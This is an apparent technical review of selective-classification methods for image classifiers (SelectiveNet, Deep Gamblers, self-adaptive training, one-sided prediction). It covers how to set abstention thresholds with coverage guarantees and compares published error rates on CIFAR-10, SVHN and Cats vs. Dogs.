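The argument is plausible, and *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) describes a method called IPIV, which predicts a range for a numerical value and trains one of its outputs on all inputs for the same reason. But the SelectiveNet paper gives no results with the auxiliary head removed. The only observation it offers in support is that selective risk is poor when α is very small, which is when the auxiliary loss dominates. This is evidence against giving the auxiliary head too much weight, but it doesn't show that the head is needed.

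Because the loss includes the target coverage c, a separate network is trained for each target. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained SelectiveNet for six targets on CIFAR-10, from 70% to 95%, and for four each on SVHN and Cats vs. Dogs. A single network can also be used at other coverages by moving the threshold on its selection output, and on CIFAR-10 this raised the error little when the new coverage was close to the original target. At 70% coverage, the network trained for 75% had an error rate of 0.31%, against 0.32% for the one trained for 70% and 0.51% for the one trained for 90%. At 80% coverage, the network trained for 90% had the lowest error of the five they compared, though by no more than the noise between runs. Training for a specific coverage therefore seems to matter less than one would expect from the story of Alice and Bob, at least between 70% and 90%.

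### Deep Gamblers

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, took the target coverage out of the loss. They also did without separate heads. A classifier for m classes gets one more output, for abstaining, and the softmax layer makes all m + 1 outputs sum to 1. Ordinary training maximises the logarithm of p_true, the probability given to the true class. Deep Gamblers instead maximises

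log(p_true + p_abstain / o)

where o is a number that the user chooses. Probability placed on abstaining earns partial credit whatever the true label turns out to be.

The formula comes from betting on horses. Each image is a race, each class is a horse, and the true label is the winner. A gambler splits her money between the horses and a reserve. A bet on the winner pays o times the stake, a bet on any other horse pays nothing, and the reserve keeps its value. If she stakes a share b of her money on the winner and holds back a share r, the race multiplies her money by ob + r. These factors multiply over many races, so her money grows fastest if she maximises the average logarithm of the factor. Dividing the factor by o gives b + r/o, the expression in the loss. The division only subtracts a constant from the logarithm, so it doesn't change the best strategy.

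If the gambler may not hold anything back, she does best to bet on each horse in proportion to its chance of winning. The loss is then ordinary cross-entropy, and the best outputs are the class probabilities. With a reserve, the best strategy depends on o, which has to lie between 1 and m for the problem to make sense:

- If o is below 1, even a winning bet returns less than the stake. Money in reserve is worth more in every outcome, so the gambler never bets.
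- If o is above m, she can spread her money evenly over all m horses and collect o/m times the total whichever wins. That is more than 1, so a reserve is never worth holding.

Between these limits, a lower o means more abstention. Suppose a photograph shows a cat with probability 0.8 and a dog with probability 0.2, and nothing in the image could reveal which. The following table compares three possible outputs at two values of o by their average loss, which is minus the average of the logarithm above.

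| Output for cat, dog and abstain | Average loss at o = 1.8 | Average loss at o = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.55, 0, 0.45 | **0.456** | 0.259 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.588 | **0.182** |

At o = 1.8, a pound staked on the cat returns 0.8 × 1.8 = £1.44 on average, so the bet is worth making. The gambler would be left with nothing if she staked everything on the cat and the dog won, so she does best to hold back 45% of her money. At o = 1.2, a pound returns only £0.96 on average, so she should keep all her money.

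*Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (2020), a follow-up to Deep Gamblers, gives the best outputs for any two-class problem. Let p be the probability of the likelier class. If p is below 1/o, all the weight goes on abstaining. Otherwise

p_abstain = o(1 − p) / (o − 1)

and the rest goes on the likelier class. For the photograph at o = 1.8, this is 1.8 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.45. (A remark in the follow-up has a higher value encouraging abstention, but the formula gives the opposite.)

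The gambler stops betting altogether at p = 1/o, which is the threshold in Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of d = 1 − 1/o. With more than two classes, she likewise keeps everything when no class has a probability above 1/o. The upper limit on o also agrees with Chow's rule, since setting o = m gives d = 1 − 1/m, the penalty above which the rule never abstains.

After training, the classifier uses the abstain output as its score and declines the images with the highest values. Changing the threshold changes the coverage, so one network can supply the entire risk-coverage curve. For two classes, the formula makes the abstain output fall steadily as p rises above 1/o. A network that output the exact class probabilities would therefore rank those images just as softmax response does. Liu and colleagues accept that one can calculate the best abstain output from the class probabilities without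 special training. They think their loss helps by making the network learn better features. Later researchers have disagreed about how much the abstain output itself contributes.

Networks trained with this loss may learn only to abstain if o is low. On CIFAR-10 this happened when o was below 6.3. An untrained network can do little better than give each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, for a loss of ln 10, or 2.30. If it assigns all its probability to abstaining, its loss is ln o, which is only 0.79 at o = 2.2. The network then has trouble leaving that state, because training updates shrink towards zero when one softmax output is close to 1.

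By this argument, any o below 10 should be dangerous on CIFAR-10. But abstaining has a smaller advantage when o is between 6.3 and 10, so the network presumably learns to classify before the abstain output dominates.

Liu and colleagues solved the problem by starting with ordinary cross-entropy training and switching to the gambler's loss later. On CIFAR-10 they switched after 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, when o was below 6.3. They switched after 50 epochs on SVHN when o was below 6.0, and on Cats vs. Dogs for every value of o. The best single networks had o = 2.2 on CIFAR-10, 2.6 on SVHN and 2.0 on Cats vs. Dogs, so all three began with cross-entropy training.

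The value for Cats vs. Dogs is odd because it equals the number of classes. At that value, holding money back does as well as spreading it evenly over the two classes, so the network can reach the lowest loss without using the abstain output. If that output still ranks images well, the cause must be how training proceeds, since the best solution doesn't determine the ranking.

### Self-adaptive training

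Deep Gamblers gives the same credit for abstaining on every training image. *Self-Adaptive Training* (Huang, Zhang and Zhang, 2020) varies this credit according to how the network has done on each image so far.

Huang and colleagues developed the method for datasets with wrong labels. In one experiment, they assigned random labels to 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained on this set eventually fitted the corrupted labels almost perfectly. Earlier in training, though, its predictions matched the original, correct labels on about 80% of the images, while only about 60% of the training labels were correct. Because the predictions were for a time more accurate than the training labels, they used the predictions to revise the labels.

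Each training image i has a target tᵢ, a list of probabilities that begins as the label, with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. At each epoch the target moves a little towards the network's current output pᵢ:

tᵢ ← αtᵢ + (1 − α)pᵢ

Here α sets how slowly the target changes, and is unrelated to the α in SelectiveNet. If α is 0.99, each epoch replaces 1% of the target with the latest prediction. Averaging over many epochs smooths out fluctuations in the predictions. The original label can also lose almost all its weight in the target if the network keeps predicting a different class.

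For datasets with wrong labels, the network trains on the revised targets, and images with more decided targets count for more. Selective classification needs a different loss. Huang and colleagues add an abstain output, as in Deep Gamblers, and minimise the average over the training images of

−[t_label · log p_label + (1 − t_label) · log p_abstain]

where t_label is the target's current value for the labelled class. When t_label is 1, this is ordinary cross-entropy. As it falls, the reward for naming the label shrinks and the reward for abstaining grows. For any fixed t_label, the loss is lowest when p_label = t_label and p_abstain = 1 − t_label. The abstain output therefore learns to reflect how much probability the network has withheld from the label over the course of training.

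The next table shows how slowly the targets move at α = 0.99. For simplicity, it assumes the network gives the label the same probability at every epoch, 0.95 for an easy image and 0.20 for a hard one.

| Epochs | t_label, easy image | t_label, hard image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.24 |

The easy image remains an almost ordinary training example throughout. From about the hundredth epoch, the hard image trains the network more to abstain than to predict its label. In real training, the target and the network's output influence each other, since the output also moves towards the target. If the network gives the label exactly probability t_label, the target stops moving.

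The slow drift probably also protects against the collapse that affects Deep Gamblers. An untrained network gives every label a low probability, so it would learn to abstain on everything if the targets followed its predictions quickly. At α = 0.99, the original label makes up 90% of the target after ten epochs. Huang and colleagues used this value for selective classification and let the targets move from the start. For wrong labels, they used α = 0.9 and held the targets fixed for the first 60 epochs. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis on selective prediction, also describes the selective version with such a delay, so that the network learns the classes before it learns to abstain.

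If a training photograph of a cat is labeled "dog", the loss for wrong labels can shift the target from "dog" to "cat", and the network then learns the correct class. With the selective loss, a low t_label only moves weight from "dog" to "abstain", so the image never becomes an example of a cat. The network may then learn to abstain on similar photographs, although they are easy to classify.

Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2021) kept the update rule and the selective loss in the journal version, *Self-Adaptive Training*, and named storage as a disadvantage. A full list of targets for ImageNet, with 1.2 million images and 1,000 classes, takes about 4.5 gigabytes. But the selective loss uses only the target for the labelled class, so storing one number per image would be enough. Unlike checkpoint disagreement, self-adaptive training uses the network's history only during training, so classifying a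 new image takes a single forward pass.

### One-sided prediction

The last of the four methods has no output for abstaining. Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama (2020), in *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction*, look for an acceptance region for each class, a set of inputs that the classifier can safely give that label. It abstains on whatever lies outside all the regions. Writing S₁ to S_K for the regions, X for the input and Y for its true label, the problem is to

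maximise P(X ∈ S₁) + … + P(X ∈ S_K)

subject to P(X is in some S_k but Y ≠ k) ≤ ε, with no overlap between regions.

The sum is the coverage, so this formulation maximises coverage while limiting the error to ε, whereas SelectiveNet fixes the coverage and minimises the error. The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all inputs, which is Chow's error rate, and not as a share of accepted inputs, which is the selective risk.

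In an example from the paper, a single input x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the chance that the label is 1 equals x. A classifier that answers everything is wrong at least a quarter of the time. When the allowed error ε is smaller than that, the best regions to answer are at the two ends, where the label is most certain. The classifier predicts label 1 for x above 1 − √ε and label 2 for x up to √ε. If ε is 0.01, each region is 0.1 wide, so coverage is 20% and the selective risk is 0.01/0.20, or 5%. Quadrupling ε to 0.04 doubles both coverage and selective risk, to 40% and 10%.

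The difficult part of the general problem is the ban on overlap, because it ties each region to all the others. Gangrade and colleagues drop it. If each class has its own error allowance ε_k, and the allowances add up to at most ε, the problem splits into one for each class:

maximise P(X ∈ S_k) subject to P(X ∈ S_k and Y ≠ k) ≤ ε_k

These are the one-sided problems that give the method its name. For the class "cat", the task is to find the largest set of images that contains very few non-cats. The regions can now overlap, but only slightly, because an image in two regions is an error for at least one of them, and the allowances limit the errors. Gangrade and colleagues prove that removing the overlaps leaves coverage within 2ε of the best possible. In their experiments, the overlaps were far smaller than this. On CIFAR-10, they contained 0.09% of the images at a target error of 2%, and a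 share that rounded to zero at 0.5%.

A network can't be trained directly on yes-or-no membership of a region, so each class k gets a smooth output f_k between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of −log f_k over the images of class k, while keeping the average of −log(1 − f_k) over all other images below a limit φ_k. The first average is small when the region includes most of class k, and the second is small when it excludes the other classes. An earlier version of the objective also included −log f_k for images of other classes. This made training unstable because f_k should be close to zero for those images, where the logarithm changes very rapidly.

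Ten separate networks, each with its own limit, would be impractical. Trying ten values for each of ten limits would mean 10¹⁰ combinations. Gangrade and colleagues therefore use one network with a shared body and a softmax layer, and let training set the limits itself. Calling the two averages A_k and B_k, the objective is the sum over classes of

A_k + λ_k(B_k − φ_k) + μφ_k

Training adjusts the network and the limits φ_k to make this objective small, while adjusting the weights λ_k, which cannot be negative, to make it large. If the network accepts too many images of other classes as class k, B_k exceeds φ_k and λ_k rises, which increases the penalty for the violation. Raising the limit enough would remove the violation, but each unit of increase adds μ to the objective. Once φ_k settles at a positive value, λ_k must equal μ, so μ acts as a common penalty rate across classes for accepting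 images of the wrong class. It is the only number in the objective that the user has to choose.

The method starts from a network already trained with ordinary cross-entropy. To preserve its features, Gangrade and colleagues update the last layer at every epoch but the main body only once every 20 epochs. They train a network for each of 30 values of μ and try 100 thresholds on each. From the 3,000 combinations, they choose the one with the highest coverage on held-out data among those that meet the target error.

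The trained network classifies a new image by finding the class with the largest softmax output, and it abstains if that output is below the threshold. This is softmax response, an older abstention rule, applied to a network trained with a different loss. Any advantage of the method must therefore come from how that loss changes the network's outputs.

### What each method requires

| Method | Addition to an ordinary classifier | New network for each coverage? | Setting tuned in the original experiments | Special steps in training |
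| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SelectiveNet | selection head and auxiliary head | yes | none reported | none |
| Deep Gamblers | one output | no | o | ordinary training first, if o is low |
| Self-adaptive training | one output | no | none reported | a running target for each image |
| One-sided prediction | none | not necessarily | μ | ordinary training first, then slow updates to the main body |

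Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2019 and criticised SelectiveNet for changing the architecture, needing retraining for each coverage, and lacking simple end-to-end training. Their reason for the last criticism was that the loss needs an interior point method, a family of techniques for optimisation under constraints. This seems unfair because, although Geifman and El-Yaniv do use that name, their loss is an ordinary smooth penalty, and they trained the image networks with standard stochastic gradient descent.

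Liu and colleagues' method can use one network for every coverage, but finding a good value of o can take many training runs. For CIFAR-10, they tried values from 2 to 9.8 in steps of 0.2, which took 40 runs, while SelectiveNet needed one network for each of six coverages. Someone who already knows a good value of o needs only one run. Liu and colleagues also tried choosing a different o for each coverage, which would again require several networks, but on CIFAR-10 and SVHN this never gave a lower test error than the best single network.

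A good value of o doesn't seem to carry over from one set-up to another. Gangrade and colleagues tested Deep Gamblers with ResNet-32 networks in place of VGG-16, and for a target error of 0.5% their best values were 1.18 on CIFAR-10, 1.13 on SVHN and 1.34 on Cats vs. Dogs. All three are well below the values that Liu and colleagues chose. Gangrade and colleagues found them partly by accident, because they searched between 1 and 2 instead of the intended 1 to 10. When they spread the same 40 values over the wider range, coverage on CIFAR-10 at a target error of 1% fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. The spacing of the search alone changed coverage by about three points, which is a reason for caution about small gaps between published results.

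Another disadvantage of separate networks is that their decisions may be inconsistent. With one network and a movable threshold, an image declined at 90% coverage is also declined at 80%. With two SelectiveNets, the one trained for 80% coverage may answer an image that the one trained for 90% declined. Someone who wants to send images through a series of classifiers that use more and more computation may need consistent decisions. One-sided prediction can have the same problem, since the best μ may differ between target errors, but on CIFAR-10 the same μ was best for all 20 targets from 0.5% to 10%. On SVHN, Gangrade and colleagues found only two test images with inconsistent decisions.

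Researchers still use several of these methods, often as baselines or as parts of new methods. Rabanser and Papernot included self-adaptive training among the four methods they compared on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Stanford Cars, and cited SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers as earlier work. *Selective Prediction Intervals* adapts SelectiveNet's selection and auxiliary heads to networks that predict a range instead of a label. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which is about language models that abstain partway through their reasoning, mentions SelectiveNet only as background.

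Mishra and colleagues started from an earlier finding that a trained SelectiveNet does better when one ignores its selection head and ranks the images by softmax response. They add a term to SelectiveNet's loss that grows with the squared difference between the selection output and the softmax response, optionally raised to a power. This gives the selection head a training signal even when all the training losses are small. They report better results than with SelectiveNet or Deep Gamblers on CIFAR-100, Stanford Cars and a 100-class version of ImageNet.

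## Setting a target coverage and checking what is delivered

A user who wants answers to 80% of the inputs has to turn that figure into a threshold. The networks trained to abstain need this step as much as softmax response does. The usual procedure is:

1. Take n images that the network did not train on, from the same source as the images it will classify later. These form the threshold-setting set.
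2. Compute the confidence score of each image.
3. Put the threshold τ at the 100(1 − c) percentile of the scores, where c is the target coverage.
4. Answer a new image if its score is at least τ, and abstain otherwise.
5. Measure the realised coverage, which is the share of images answered in a separate test set.

With c = 0.8 and n = 2,000, the threshold is the 20th percentile, or roughly the 1,600th highest score. Setting the threshold requires no true labels, so unlabelled images from the classifier's everyday use are enough. If a high score means low confidence, as with the abstain output of Deep Gamblers, the threshold is the 100c-th percentile and the classifier classifies only the images at or below it.

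The procedure assumes that few scores are equal. If the top 30% of images all have a softmax response that rounds to 1, no threshold can give a coverage between zero and 30%. Papers also differ in how they treat a score equal to the threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv's classifier answers in that case, while the formula in the benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues has the classifier abstain. This choice affects a single image when every score is distinct, but many when a large group shares the threshold score.

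### Why training images give the wrong threshold

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested softmax response and SelectiveNet on CIFAR-10 without calibrating either on a held-out set. They took the softmax-response threshold from the training images and let each SelectiveNet network answer whenever its selection head's output was above 0.5. The realised coverages on test images were as follows.

| Target coverage | Softmax response, threshold from training images | SelectiveNet, uncorrected |
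| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 60.19% | 77.34% |
| 75% | 64.16% | 80.17% |
| 80% | 68.01% | 82.63% |
| 85% | 72.05% | 85.34% |
| 90% | 76.41% | 87.74% |
| 95% | 82.30% | 90.99% |
| Average miss, in points | 11.98 | 3.63 |

Softmax response fell short of every target coverage. A trained network has fitted its training images closely and gives most of them a very high softmax response. New images get lower responses on average, so a threshold that rejects 30% of the training images rejects nearly 40% of new ones. At the 95% target, a user would expect to handle 50 of every 1,000 images by hand but would have to handle 177.

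SelectiveNet's coverage was too high for targets up to 85% and too low for 90% and 95%. One reason is that the loss constrains the average selection output, while the classifier compares each output with 0.5. If four images have outputs of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 0.7, but the classifier answers three of the four, a coverage of 75%. The loss also doesn't penalize coverage above the target. The shortfalls at 90% and 95% probably have the same cause as those of softmax response, which is that new images get lower outputs than training images. Geifman and El-Yaniv did not test these causes separately. They write that a constraint imposed during training will generally not hold exactly on test data, and that the high capacity of neural networks can make the misses larger.

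Such misses also distort comparisons between methods. Someone who trusted the targets would compare softmax response's error rate at 60% coverage with SelectiveNet's at 77%, as if both had answered 70% of the images. Setting the threshold at a percentile of the scores on held-out images removes the problem for both methods, because it depends only on how the scores are distributed on new images, not on whether the selection outputs average 0.7 or whether 0.5 is a sensible cutoff.

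### The margin around the target

Even with held-out images, the realised coverage will differ a little from the target, because any set of images is a sample. The simpler case is checking a threshold that is already fixed. Suppose the classifier answers a share φ̂ of n new test images, and its true coverage at this threshold is φ. Each image has the same chance φ of getting an answer, so φ̂ behaves like the share of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such a share can stray:

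P(|φ̂ − φ| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Geifman and El-Yaniv print this bound without the minus sign. The right-hand side would then be at least 2, which is useless as a limit on a probability, but the margin they derive is correct. To obtain it, set the right-hand side equal to δ, the chance of failure that one is willing to accept. Taking logarithms gives 2nε² = ln(2/δ), and so

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured coverage is within ε of the true coverage.

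Hoeffding's inequality holds for any one threshold fixed in advance, so this argument doesn't quite apply to a threshold chosen from the same n images, which is where Geifman and El-Yaniv use it. The percentile rule makes φ̂ equal to c on those images, whatever the sample. If the sample happens to contain unusually many easy images, the rule raises the threshold until only 80% of the sample passes, and the measured coverage doesn't show that the sample was unrepresentative. A sample can give accurate coverage estimates at most thresholds and misleading ones at a few, and the percentile rule may pick one of those few.

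The solution is a bound that holds at every threshold at once. One could divide δ among 1,000 candidate thresholds and apply Hoeffding's inequality to each, but with 2,000 images and δ = 0.05 this would widen the margin from 3.0 points to 5.1. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality avoids that cost. Writing φ̂(τ) and φ(τ) for the measured and true coverage at threshold τ, it states that

P(largest gap |φ̂(τ) − φ(τ)| over all τ > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

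Coverage can only fall as the threshold rises, so the gaps at neighbouring thresholds are closely related, and there are far fewer independent chances of a large gap than the number of thresholds suggests. The right-hand side is the same as in Hoeffding's inequality, so the margin is the same too, but it holds for any threshold, even one the user picks after seeing the scores.

For n = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is ln 40, or 3.689. Dividing by 4,000 gives 0.000922, and the square root is 0.030, a margin of 3.0 percentage points. The margins for other values of n are below.

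| Images in the threshold-setting set | Margin at δ = 0.05 | Margin at δ = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 6.1 points | 7.3 points |
| 2,000 | 3.0 points | 3.6 points |
| 5,000 | 1.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 20,000 | 1.0 points | 1.2 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many images. Cutting the chance of failure from 5% to 1% widens the margin by only a fifth. A user who has 2,000 images and needs at least 80% coverage can aim for about 83%.

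Xu, Guo and Wei (2025), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality for a threshold chosen in this way. They use half of δ for coverage and the other half for a bound on the error, so their margin contains ln(4/δ) instead of ln(2/δ). With the 10,000 images they set aside for CIFAR-10, this raises the margin only from 1.4 to 1.5 percentage points at δ = 0.05.

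The true coverage usually misses the target by much less than the margin, because the bound must also hold at 50% coverage, where coverage varies most. For a target of 80% and sets of 2,000 images used to choose the threshold, the standard deviation of the true coverage across sets is about √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000), or 0.9 percentage points. About 19 sets in 20 would therefore give a true coverage within 1.8 points of the target.

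### How closely benchmarks met their targets

Geifman and El-Yaniv report realised coverage only for the uncorrected thresholds, but Pugnana and colleagues measured it for 18 methods on 44 datasets, at seven target coverages from 70% to 99%. They used 10% of each dataset to set thresholds and 20% for testing. The table shows results for softmax response on the three image datasets and for a method called SCross on Cats vs. Dogs.

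| Target coverage | CIFAR-10, softmax response | SVHN, softmax response | Cats vs. Dogs, softmax response | Cats vs. Dogs, SCross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 70.3% | 70.9% | 69.1% | 82.0% |
| 80% | 79.9% | 80.7% | 80.4% | 88.0% |
| 90% | 90.2% | 90.5% | 91.2% | 93.6% |
| 95% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 96.9% |

The CIFAR-10 network was a VGG-16, the same architecture that had 60.19% coverage for a target of 70% when the threshold was set on training images. All 16 methods tested on CIFAR-10 came within 1.1 points of every target. With 6,000 images for setting the threshold and 12,000 for testing, sampling alone should produce misses with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points at 80% coverage, so it can account for most of the misses observed.

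SCross is an exception because it does not set aside images for choosing the threshold. It is meant for small datasets, where holding images back from training may reduce accuracy. It splits the data into several parts, trains a network on all but one part, scores the part left out, and repeats this until every image has a score. It then sets the threshold from the pooled scores, which avoids the mistake of using a network's scores on its own training images. But the pooled scores come from several networks, and the final classifier may be more or less confident than they were. On Cats vs. Dogs, coverage was 12 points above the 70% target with SCross and almost 15 points above it with AUCross, a related method. On one of the tabular datasets, their coverage was 7 and 10 points below target. On CIFAR-10, SCross was about a point off.

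SelectiveNet also missed its target on SVHN, answering 80.7% of images instead of 75%, even though it had a proper set of nearly 10,000 images for setting the threshold. This miss is about ten times what sampling would typically cause. When Pugnana and colleagues ranked the images by softmax response instead, SelectiveNet answered 75.9%, so the problem seems to be in the selection outputs. If many images had outputs exactly at the threshold and the code answered them all, coverage could jump this much, although the published formula rejects such ties.

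Small datasets gave the least reliable coverages. On BreastMNIST, a medical image dataset, realised coverage for a 70% target ranged from 59.8% to 78.4% across methods. Misses of this size are unsurprising with so little data, since the margin at δ = 0.05 is 13.6 points when the threshold is set on 100 images.

Across all the datasets, Pugnana and colleagues counted how often each method reached its target. With no tolerance, the success rates on two-class problems ranged from about 40% to 57%. Rates near 50% are expected, because even a well-placed threshold should land slightly below its target about half the time. With a tolerance of two points, the best method succeeded 97.6% of the time on two-class problems, and four methods always succeeded on problems with more classes. Any coverage above the target counts as a success, however far above, which helps explain how SCross could have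 the highest success rate at zero tolerance while missing its target by 12 points on Cats vs. Dogs.

The uncertainties published with these coverages are too small. Pugnana and colleagues estimated them by resampling the test images with the threshold fixed, and they acknowledge that this captures only variation in the test set. On Cats vs. Dogs, the set used to choose the threshold has half as many images as the test set, so the variation from choosing the threshold, which they left out, is larger than the variation they measured.

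The realised coverages in the 2022 experiments of Rabanser and colleagues are even closer to their targets, but they are weak evidence of how well a threshold carries over to new data. For six methods on CIFAR-10, SVHN and Cats vs. Dogs, every coverage is within 0.2 points of its target. However, the coverages for CIFAR-10 and SVHN are identical to the last decimal for all six methods at every target, and those for Cats vs. Dogs differ from them only at 95%. Separate measurements on three test sets would almost never agree so exactly.

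### A fixed threshold or a ranking of the test set

Researchers who have a complete test set can hit a target coverage exactly. For a target of 80%, they rank the test images by confidence and count the top 80% as answered. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) set their thresholds this way in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, using the test data without its labels.

The ranking uses no labels, so it doesn't reveal which answers are wrong. It also puts all methods at the same coverage, which makes their error rates easier to compare. Raising the coverage of Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 network from 80% to 81% would increase its selective risk from 1.23% to between 1.3% and 1.4%, judging by its marginal error rates on either side of 80%. A difference of that size between two methods could therefore come entirely from a one-point difference in realised coverage.

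But ranking is impossible when each image needs a decision as soon as it arrives, because whether an image belongs to the top 80% depends on images that have not arrived yet. Among the ten photographs at the start, the one with a score of 0.64 ranks eighth and gets an answer at 80% coverage. If the two photographs with lower scores had not arrived yet, it would rank last of eight, and the same rule would reject it. A classifier in use therefore needs a threshold fixed in advance, and its coverage will vary with the images it receives. Ranking, by contrast, keeps coverage at 80% by abstaining on a fifth of every batch, even if all the images are easy.

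Xu and colleagues tested a compromise that recomputes the threshold for each new image. They add the new image's score to the held-out scores, and the classifier answers if that score ranks high enough. With 2,000 held-out images and a target of 80%, it must be among the top 1,601 of 2,001. If the new image comes from the same source as the held-out images, its score is equally likely to take any rank, so its chance of getting an answer is 1,601/2,001, just over 80%. This guarantee needs no margin, but it is an average over the held-out sets one might have drawn, so coverage with a particular set can still fall below the target.

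Recomputing the threshold adds little if coverage is the only goal. A new image is among the top 1,601 exactly when it scores above the 1,601st highest held-out score, which is a fixed threshold one place below the usual one. Xu and colleagues recompute the threshold for a later step that limits the error. In 100 repetitions of their CIFAR-10 experiments, the recomputed and fixed thresholds both met the coverage targets and performed almost identically.

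The choice between a fixed threshold and a ranking matters most when people have to handle the abstentions. The staff in the earlier example can check 200 of each day's 1,000 images. Even if the true coverage is exactly 80%, a fixed threshold will produce about 175 to 225 abstentions on 19 days out of 20, and more than 200 on nearly half of all days. If the decisions can wait until evening, the staff can rank the day's images and check the 200 with the lowest scores. Otherwise, the threshold has to aim for a coverage above 80%. At a true coverage of 82.5%, the classifier would abstain on 175 images on an average day and on more than 200 on about 2% of days.

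## Error at each coverage on CIFAR-10, SVHN and Cats vs. Dogs

Researchers have published selective-risk figures for these three datasets since 2019, but most of the tables compare networks that different teams trained. For their 2022 preprint, Rabanser and colleagues ran six methods themselves, all on VGG-16: softmax response, Monte Carlo dropout, SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers, self-adaptive training and the 2022 version of their own checkpoint disagreement method. At full coverage, the six error rates are within 0.07 percentage points of each other on CIFAR-10, 0.09 on SVHN and 0.15 on Cats vs. Dogs, so no method starts with much of an advantage.

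In the 2025 journal version, Rabanser and colleagues replaced these experiments with new ones on a different network and dropped SVHN and Cats vs. Dogs. They also left out SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and Monte Carlo dropout, because earlier studies had found that a variant of self-adaptive training outperformed all three.

The next three tables give the 2022 selective risks in per cent, with the original figures in brackets. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured the original figures for softmax response, Monte Carlo dropout and SelectiveNet. Liu and colleagues measured those for Deep Gamblers, and Huang and colleagues measured those for self-adaptive training. The last column gives the oracle curve for the network used for softmax response in 2022.

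### CIFAR-10

| Coverage | Softmax response | Monte Carlo dropout | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-adaptive training | Checkpoint disagreement | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 6.07 (6.79) | 6.07 (6.79) | 6.13 (6.79) | 6.11 (6.12) | 6.06 (6.05) | 6.07 | 6.07 |
| 95% | 4.48 (4.55) | 4.48 (4.58) | 4.08 (4.16) | 3.47 (3.49) | 3.32 (3.37) | 3.24 | 1.13 |
| 90% | 2.78 (2.89) | 2.87 (2.92) | 2.29 (2.43) | 2.19 (2.19) | 1.90 (1.93) | 1.83 | 0 |
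| 80% | 1.05 (1.05) | 1.01 (1.08) | 0.81 (0.86) | 0.66 (0.66) | 0.65 (0.67) | 0.64 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.47 (0.42) | 0.42 (0.43) | 0.30 (0.32) | 0.41 (0.43) | 0.32 (0.34) | 0.34 | 0 |

With softmax response, abstaining on a tenth of the images cuts the error rate by more than half, and abstaining on a fifth cuts it by about five sixths. Below full coverage, every 2022 figure is within 0.14 points of the original, and the methods rank in almost the same order.

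The network behind the 2022 softmax-response figures had an error 0.72 points lower than the 2019 network's at full coverage, but only 0.07 points lower at 95% coverage. Nearly all the improvement must therefore have been on the least confident 5% of images. That is possible, but the agreement at 95% coverage is a little closer than one would expect from networks whose full-coverage errors differ this much. The 2022 preprint also reports identical realised coverages on different datasets, as mentioned above, so its second decimals deserve little weight.

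The original SelectiveNet table gives the same full-coverage error, 6.79%, for all three methods. This is evidently the error of the ordinary network, since the SelectiveNet version that abstains least was trained for 95% coverage. The figure therefore doesn't show how accurate the SelectiveNet networks would be if they classified every image.

### SVHN

| Coverage | Softmax response | Monte Carlo dropout | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-adaptive training | Checkpoint disagreement | Oracle |
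| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 2.68 (3.21) | 2.68 (3.21) | 2.77 (3.21) | 2.72 (3.24) | 2.71 (2.75) | 2.68 | 2.68 |
| 95% | 1.15 (1.39) | 1.12 (1.40) | 1.07 (1.40) | 1.01 (1.36) | 0.95 (0.96) | 0.88 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.82 (0.89) | 0.76 (0.90) | 0.71 (0.82) | 0.63 (0.76) | 0.58 (0.60) | 0.55 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.55 (0.61) | 0.53 (0.61) | 0.48 (0.53) | 0.43 (0.51) | 0.37 (0.43) | 0.38 | 0 |
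| 70% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

On SVHN, self-adaptive training's lead over Deep Gamblers at 95% coverage shrank from 0.40 percentage points to 0.06 when all the methods started from a full-coverage error of about 2.7%. In the original comparison, its error at 95% coverage was 0.96%, against 1.36% for Deep Gamblers and about 1.4% for the rest. Huang and colleagues took the other methods' results from the earlier papers, where full-coverage error was 3.21% or more, while their own network started from 2.75%.

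In the 2022 results for this dataset, reducing coverage from 80% to 70% lowered the error under softmax response only from 0.55% to 0.50%. These results don't support Geifman and El-Yaniv's stated reason for stopping at 80%, which was that lower coverages give nearly perfect models.

### Cats vs. Dogs

| Coverage | Softmax response | Monte Carlo dropout | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-adaptive training | Checkpoint disagreement | Oracle |
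| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 3.48 (3.58) | 3.48 (3.58) | 3.56 (3.58) | 3.41 (2.93) | 3.45 (3.01) | 3.48 | 3.48 |
| 95% | 1.92 (1.91) | 1.95 (1.92) | 1.61 (1.62) | 1.43 (1.23) | 1.45 (1.25) | 1.51 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.13 (1.10) | 1.09 (1.10) | 0.95 (0.93) | 0.69 (0.59) | 0.57 (0.59) | 0.60 | 0 |
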